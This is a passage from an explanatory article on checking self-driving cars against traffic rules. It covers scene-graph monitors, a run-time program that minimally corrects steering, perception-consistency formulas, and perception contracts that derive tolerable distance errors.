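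One cause of error was that the program always assumes the road has three lanes, with the ego vehicle in the middle one. On a road with a single lane in each direction, it could report a left lane for overtaking where there is only oncoming traffic. The program was also slow, taking 0.8 to 5.2 seconds per image on the group's computer, depending mainly on the image's resolution. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 16 to 104 metres in that time.

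Toledo later trained vision-language models to produce graphs from a single camera image. The models write each graph as short statements, such as "ego vehicle, is in, ego lane". The monitor can then run without the simulator's hidden information, but it will check the rule against any false statement the models make about a distance or a lane.

### Correcting the car while it drives

A monitor that only records violations cannot prevent a collision. Toledo therefore built a program that, when the driving system is about to break a rule, makes the smallest change to its commands that satisfies the rule. If the 5-metre rule allows at most 0.1 degrees of steering beyond what the lane requires, and the network's command exceeds what the lane requires by 3 degrees, the program would reduce the excess to 0.1 degrees.

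Correction needs a faster and more detailed graph than monitoring. Toledo used UniAD, a model that detects objects in three dimensions and identifies lanes. Additional software calculates the distances between objects, accounts for hidden objects and assigns each vehicle to a lane. The correction program then adjusts the steering or acceleration without changing the driving network, so engineers can add it to a system they can't retrain. Toledo reports that the program reduced infractions in three driving systems with different designs.

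For the 5-metre rule, this program works much like the line of hand-written code that sets a positive steering angle to zero. The main difference is that the program gets its precondition from a graph that other rules also use. It cannot correct a command to steer into a motorcycle that UniAD has missed. It can also do harm if the graph includes a vehicle that isn't there. If a reflection looks like a car on the left, the program might block a swerve that would have avoided a pallet.

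A network trained with T4PC's penalties should need fewer run-time corrections, and the correction program could catch some of its remaining violations. But if training and correction both used graphs from the same faulty perception software, both would leave the same vehicles unprotected.

### Rules about perception itself

Engineers can also write formulas about what the perception system reports over time, using a logic such as *Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic*. A formula can refer to an object in one video frame and compare its type, position or outline with what the system reports in later frames. The monitoring tool PerceMon checks similar formulas while the perception system runs.

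A useful formula to accompany the 5-metre rule could be:

"If the system reports a vehicle within 5 metres on the left, then in the next frame it reports the same vehicle within 1 metre of its previous relative position."

Suppose the monitor flags any reported car whose relative position changes by more than 1 metre between frames. At ten frames a second, this limit allows a relative speed of up to 10 metres per second. If a reported car disappears for three frames, the monitor detects the fault without needing the car's true position. It would also raise a false alarm when a car overtook at a relative speed of 15 metres per second, because that car moves 1.5 metres between frames. The engineer could fix this by using the car's measured speed to predict its next position.

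Such formulas detect only inconsistencies. If the system never reports a dark motorcycle, the precondition is never true and the formula holds vacuously. If the system places every car a metre too far away, its reports are consistent but wrong. An engineer has to compare the reports with lidar or another independent measurement to find these errors.

The type of data also limits what a formula can check. Toledo discusses a related method that searches a series of images for patterns in the positions of objects. It represents each object as a flat rectangle in the image, which Toledo considers too imprecise for reasoning in three dimensions. The rectangles of two cars can overlap even if one car is 30 metres behind the other, so overlap does not mean a vehicle is near.

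### How much perception error is acceptable

The earlier contract for the perception system allowed an error of half a metre in the reported distance, a limit an engineer had simply chosen. In 2023, Astorga and colleagues proposed a way to derive the limit. Their *perception contract* describes the errors a controller can tolerate while still preserving an invariant, such as a gap greater than zero.

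A deliberately simple controller shows the difference. Suppose the neighbouring vehicle stays in place, and every half second the ego vehicle sets its leftward speed, in metres per second, equal to the reported gap r in metres. It then moves 0.5r metres before the next decision. If the true gap is g, the cars do not touch as long as:

0.5r < g, or r < 2g

This inequality is the perception contract for that controller. At a true gap of 4 metres, the system may report anything below 8 metres. At 0.4 metres, it must report less than 0.8. A fixed error limit of half a metre would be stricter than necessary at the 4-metre gap. At the 0.4-metre gap, it would allow a report of 0.9 metres, and the car would move 0.45 metres and hit the vehicle beside it.

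Astorga and colleagues' software learns such contracts from a finite set of images with known true positions. An engineer can then prove that the controller preserves the gap whenever perception meets the contract, and run tests to measure how often perception meets it. The contract makes these tests more relevant to safety because they count only errors that could lead to a collision.

It does not make the tests a proof about every image. Missing a motorcycle breaks the contract whatever the motorcycle's true distance, but the tests will reveal this only if they include one that the system misses.
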